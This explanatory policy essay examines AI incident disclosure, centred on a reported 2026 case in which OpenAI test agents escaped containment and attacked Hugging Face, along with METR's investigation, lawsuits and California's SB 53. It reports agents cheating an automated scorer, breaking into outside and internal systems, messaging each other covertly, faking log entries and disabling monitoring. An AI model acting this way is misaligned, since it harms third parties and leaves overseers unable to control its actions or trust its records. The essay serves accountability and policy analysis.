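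Companies complain about the cost, and US President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The safety chapter is demanding, but it applies only to companies that can afford to train the most advanced models, so it does little to protect them from smaller competitors. The complaint about cost is stronger for the documentation that every provider must produce, because a start-up needs much the same legal help as Google but has far less revenue to pay for it.

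Companies may also doubt that the Commission would ever use its heaviest penalties. An EU official told AFP that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Banning a leading model would hurt the European businesses that use it, and a fine of several billion euros might provoke American retaliation. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law taking effect, but none of its early cases ended in a fine during the first year. Christoph thinks the investigations still made platforms take the law more seriously.

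Opening proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would show that the Commission is willing to use its new powers. The Commission could end them without a fine by accepting a binding promise from each company to report future escapes during testing within a fixed number of days. That promise would also cover part of the period that the Act leaves in doubt.

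## Outside evaluators and OpenAI's incident of July 2026

One of the escapes that the European Commission is examining happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents running on those models got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they compromised some servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

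DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects that calling the agents "rogue", as many people did, puts accountability in the wrong place. OpenAI had told the models to attempt advanced hacking, reduced their safeguards for the test and relied on containment that failed. A model has no career or licence to lose, so only the people and the company around it can answer for what it does.

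### What OpenAI disclosed and when

Hugging Face spoke first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, and the next day OpenAI (2026) said so in public. Silence would have been very risky by then, so this announcement says little about how open the company is. The later ones are more informative:

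| 2026 | What OpenAI disclosed | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Its models had attacked Hugging Face | They knew of the attack but not who was behind it |
| 28 July | The models had also used other people's accounts on a few other services | OpenAI was telling the services' owners itself |
| August | Agents had been leaving each other unapproved messages since May, and had broken into OpenAI's own systems | Only OpenAI had the records |
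| 5 September | Agents had written to outside websites | Researchers had published the story the day before |
| Early October | Agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI found this itself |

In August, OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and the tests resumed three days later.

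The September disclosure was much less creditable. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found about 17,000 posts by the agents on a dormant wiki for German software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that other AI companies have often disclosed similar escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

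### Six days inside the company

On 28 July METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed that AI companies log such incidents and open the worst ones to deeper investigation. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent researchers to run or at least review these investigations. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation the next day.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes what they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, using a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The transcripts included the models' raw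 reasoning, which companies usually keep confidential. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after reasoning that it was outside their task. METR concluded that the models mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first announcement had said they were looking for the test's answers. Correcting that account would have been hard without the transcripts.

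The agents also looked for ways to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all small-scale. METR found no case in which an agent erased its past actions, but could not rule it out. A model that switches off its log, as in the opening example, is a milder version of the same problem.

OpenAI added a question to METR's list, asking whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. METR found that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be hacked in the way the instructions require, and agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The finding helps OpenAI by moving some of the blame to the test, but OpenAI's own data support it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the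 message board.

The investigation had serious limits, most of which OpenAI set:

- It covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May and most of the break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- It did not ask whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs were any good.
- METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too.
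- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model.

METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and might have lied without anyone noticing. Using another company's model would have reduced that last risk, but it would have required giving a competitor's model access to OpenAI's private records.

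### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

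OpenAI also wrote clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If these rules had existed in May, the team that saw the message board would have known whom to tell. The changes are sensible and expensive, and a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have held up its biggest training run. But they depend heavily on monitoring, and in October OpenAI disclosed that some agents could disable it.

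### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

OpenAI's disclosures did not satisfy the authorities. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena. He had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier in return for binding commitments on security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story.

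The Federal Trade Commission followed on 14 October with subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken out of tests. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and plans to send demands to other organisations. The agency is looking for possible breaches of consumer protection law and has not accused either company of one.

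California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company misled customers and the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. The company had admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it would not give details of all the incidents it knew about.

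OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had been open about the incident and would keep working with Bonta's office. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has found. He has a point, since METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. But OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face unprecedented, and no other known escape involved so many agents.

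The court will have to settle basic facts, including how OpenAI learned it had lost control. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff made the connection the next day, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face.

Bonta wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from its risky practices. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, about half the value of the computing credit that OpenAI gave METR for its investigation. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians misled by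 OpenAI's safety claims, the total would be $2.5 billion. The total depends mainly on how a court counts violations, so other companies cannot yet tell how much a similar case would cost them.

### Whether candour paid

OpenAI's openness earned it some good will. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and he praised the two companies' work together. METR called the investigation an excellent precedent. But no American authority has publicly given OpenAI credit for what it volunteered, and none had promised to. Pilots who report a mistake to NASA, by contrast, know in advance what protection the report gives them.

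Some of OpenAI's disclosures became evidence against it. Its October admission most resembles the decision facing the head of safety, because OpenAI had found a fault in how its agents could be monitored, and outsiders might never have discovered it. About six weeks later, Bonta cited the admission in his lawsuit. A lawyer at another company could reasonably advise against publishing anything similar.

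It is much less clear that OpenAI's candour caused the lawsuit. Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI did, and the states would have investigated an attack on that scale anyway. Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI was not candid enough, since he alleges that its earlier assurances were false and its answers to his subpoenas were thin. A developer that promised less about its testing and answered subpoenas more fully would be less exposed to both complaints. On the evidence so far, disclosure has neither protected OpenAI legally nor clearly added to its punishment.

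OpenAI was also far more open with the investigators who had no power over it. It showed METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within three weeks. Bonta says his office received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If his description is fair, OpenAI may have behaved like the mine managers in New South Wales, who talked freely to inspectors until prosecutions began. A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI could set the terms of METR's visit but not the terms of a subpoena. Both explanations are probably partly true, and they support different reforms. The state needs a confidential channel if the company feared punishment, and stronger powers to get documents if it wanted control.

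### METR at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its next big investigation of a company's private data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At that rate, progress that used to take a year now takes six months, so testers have half as long to catch up.

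Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help every competitor. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing that account adds to the danger. But readers then have to take METR's word for the most important conclusion. The redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

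METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the report understated the acceleration. METR had seen the company's own data, which gave its criticism some authority. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic may have reached the conclusion independently of METR, and its wording still puts less weight on what has already happened.

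### What protects an evaluator

METR can't demand data, punish a company or delay a release. It gets access when a company invites it, and the company can decline to invite it again. Several things still protect its independence.

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It accepted credits from OpenAI, worth roughly $400,000 by METR's own estimate, but could use them only to run OpenAI's models for the investigation. OpenAI later blurred the distinction between credits and payment when Pusateri said, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, that the company had "commissioned" an independent report. That word makes METR sound like a hired auditor of the kind the White House accord will produce.

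The right to publish matters more than money, and METR's terms have improved. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested an open-weight model for misuse, OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days. For a later evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. By August 2026 METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could still remove other non-public information.

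METR responded to that power with a note at the top of the report, stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where indicated. One passage on how the main model was trained and used is marked as redacted. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. Such a note helps readers decide how much weight to give the report only if they trust METR's judgement of what is important.

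METR wants companies to invite it back, and no rule protects its work from that influence. In a footnote, it says it depends on strong working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. It admits that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but stands by its conclusions.

The earlier calculation for regulators shows how strong this pressure can be. An evaluator as patient as the patient regulator in that example would lose the equivalent of nine visits if a company stopped inviting it. If a blunt sentence has a one in five chance of ending the relationship, the evaluator loses 1.8 visits on average by including it. So even an entirely honest evaluator has good reason to soften its wording if it cares about the long run.

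By admitting this, METR meets Baier's expressibility test, because OpenAI, METR and the public all know what the relationship depends on. Readers can allow for the pressure, though they can't tell which sentences it changed. More evaluators would help a little, since a company that turned one away could expect questions from the others. But companies could choose the gentlest evaluator, so a legal right to enter would protect candour better.

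### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but it does not give outsiders access to models or records. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the law and the EU code.

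The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

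The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition badly. It injured nobody, and although the agents faked some records, lawyers could dispute whether that raised the risk of catastrophe. It is just as doubtful that the logging fault qualifies. A reporting duty that may not cover the most serious known escape is too narrow, and removing the requirement of injury would be a simple way to widen it.

There is no public count of reports under SB 53 because the law keeps individual reports out of public records and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to report, but for now it also hides whether they do. The best-known dispute over the law so far began outside the government. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of breaking the law by releasing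 GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied.

Attorney General Bonta based his case against OpenAI on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, although he can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, compared with $2,500 under the unfair business practices law. The older laws cover what OpenAI told the public about its testing and the harm its agents did to others, while SB 53 mostly regulates paperwork and reporting.

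SB 53's whistleblower protection would help the head of safety most. It forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage these risks and who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. She would need reasonable grounds to think the logging fault was that dangerous. The protection also would not cover telling the British testers, who are neither state nor federal officials.

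### Evaluators with a right to stay

Some members of Congress want to require independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, according to Reuters. Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November. Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would include:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing;
- evaluators who work inside the laboratories;
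- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

Resident evaluators would address the main weakness of METR's visit to OpenAI. METR arrived after the attack, with an agreed list of questions and a period that began in late June. An evaluator who had been in the building in May might have heard about the message board from the team that noticed it, and asked why nobody had stopped the runs. But months in the company's offices could also lead evaluators to see things as the company does. Their independence would depend largely on who employs them, how long they stay and whether the company can send them away.

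David Sacks repeated his charge of "regulatory capture", but the plan would also expose Anthropic to a government that has already blocked its models once, an odd request if the aim is to control the regulator.

A right of entry alone would not make companies candid. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has a legal right to wreckage, records and witnesses, and the law keeps its official reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI would let a company help investigators establish what happened without their report being used against it in such a lawsuit. Prosecutors could still gather their own evidence, as Bonta is trying to do.

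If the government could block a training run, officials would also need the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, which Anthropic least wants competitors to see. A law could require companies to give it to a few named officials and make leaking it a crime. Without such a rule, the government would have to rely on the same redacted report as the public when deciding whether to stop a training run.
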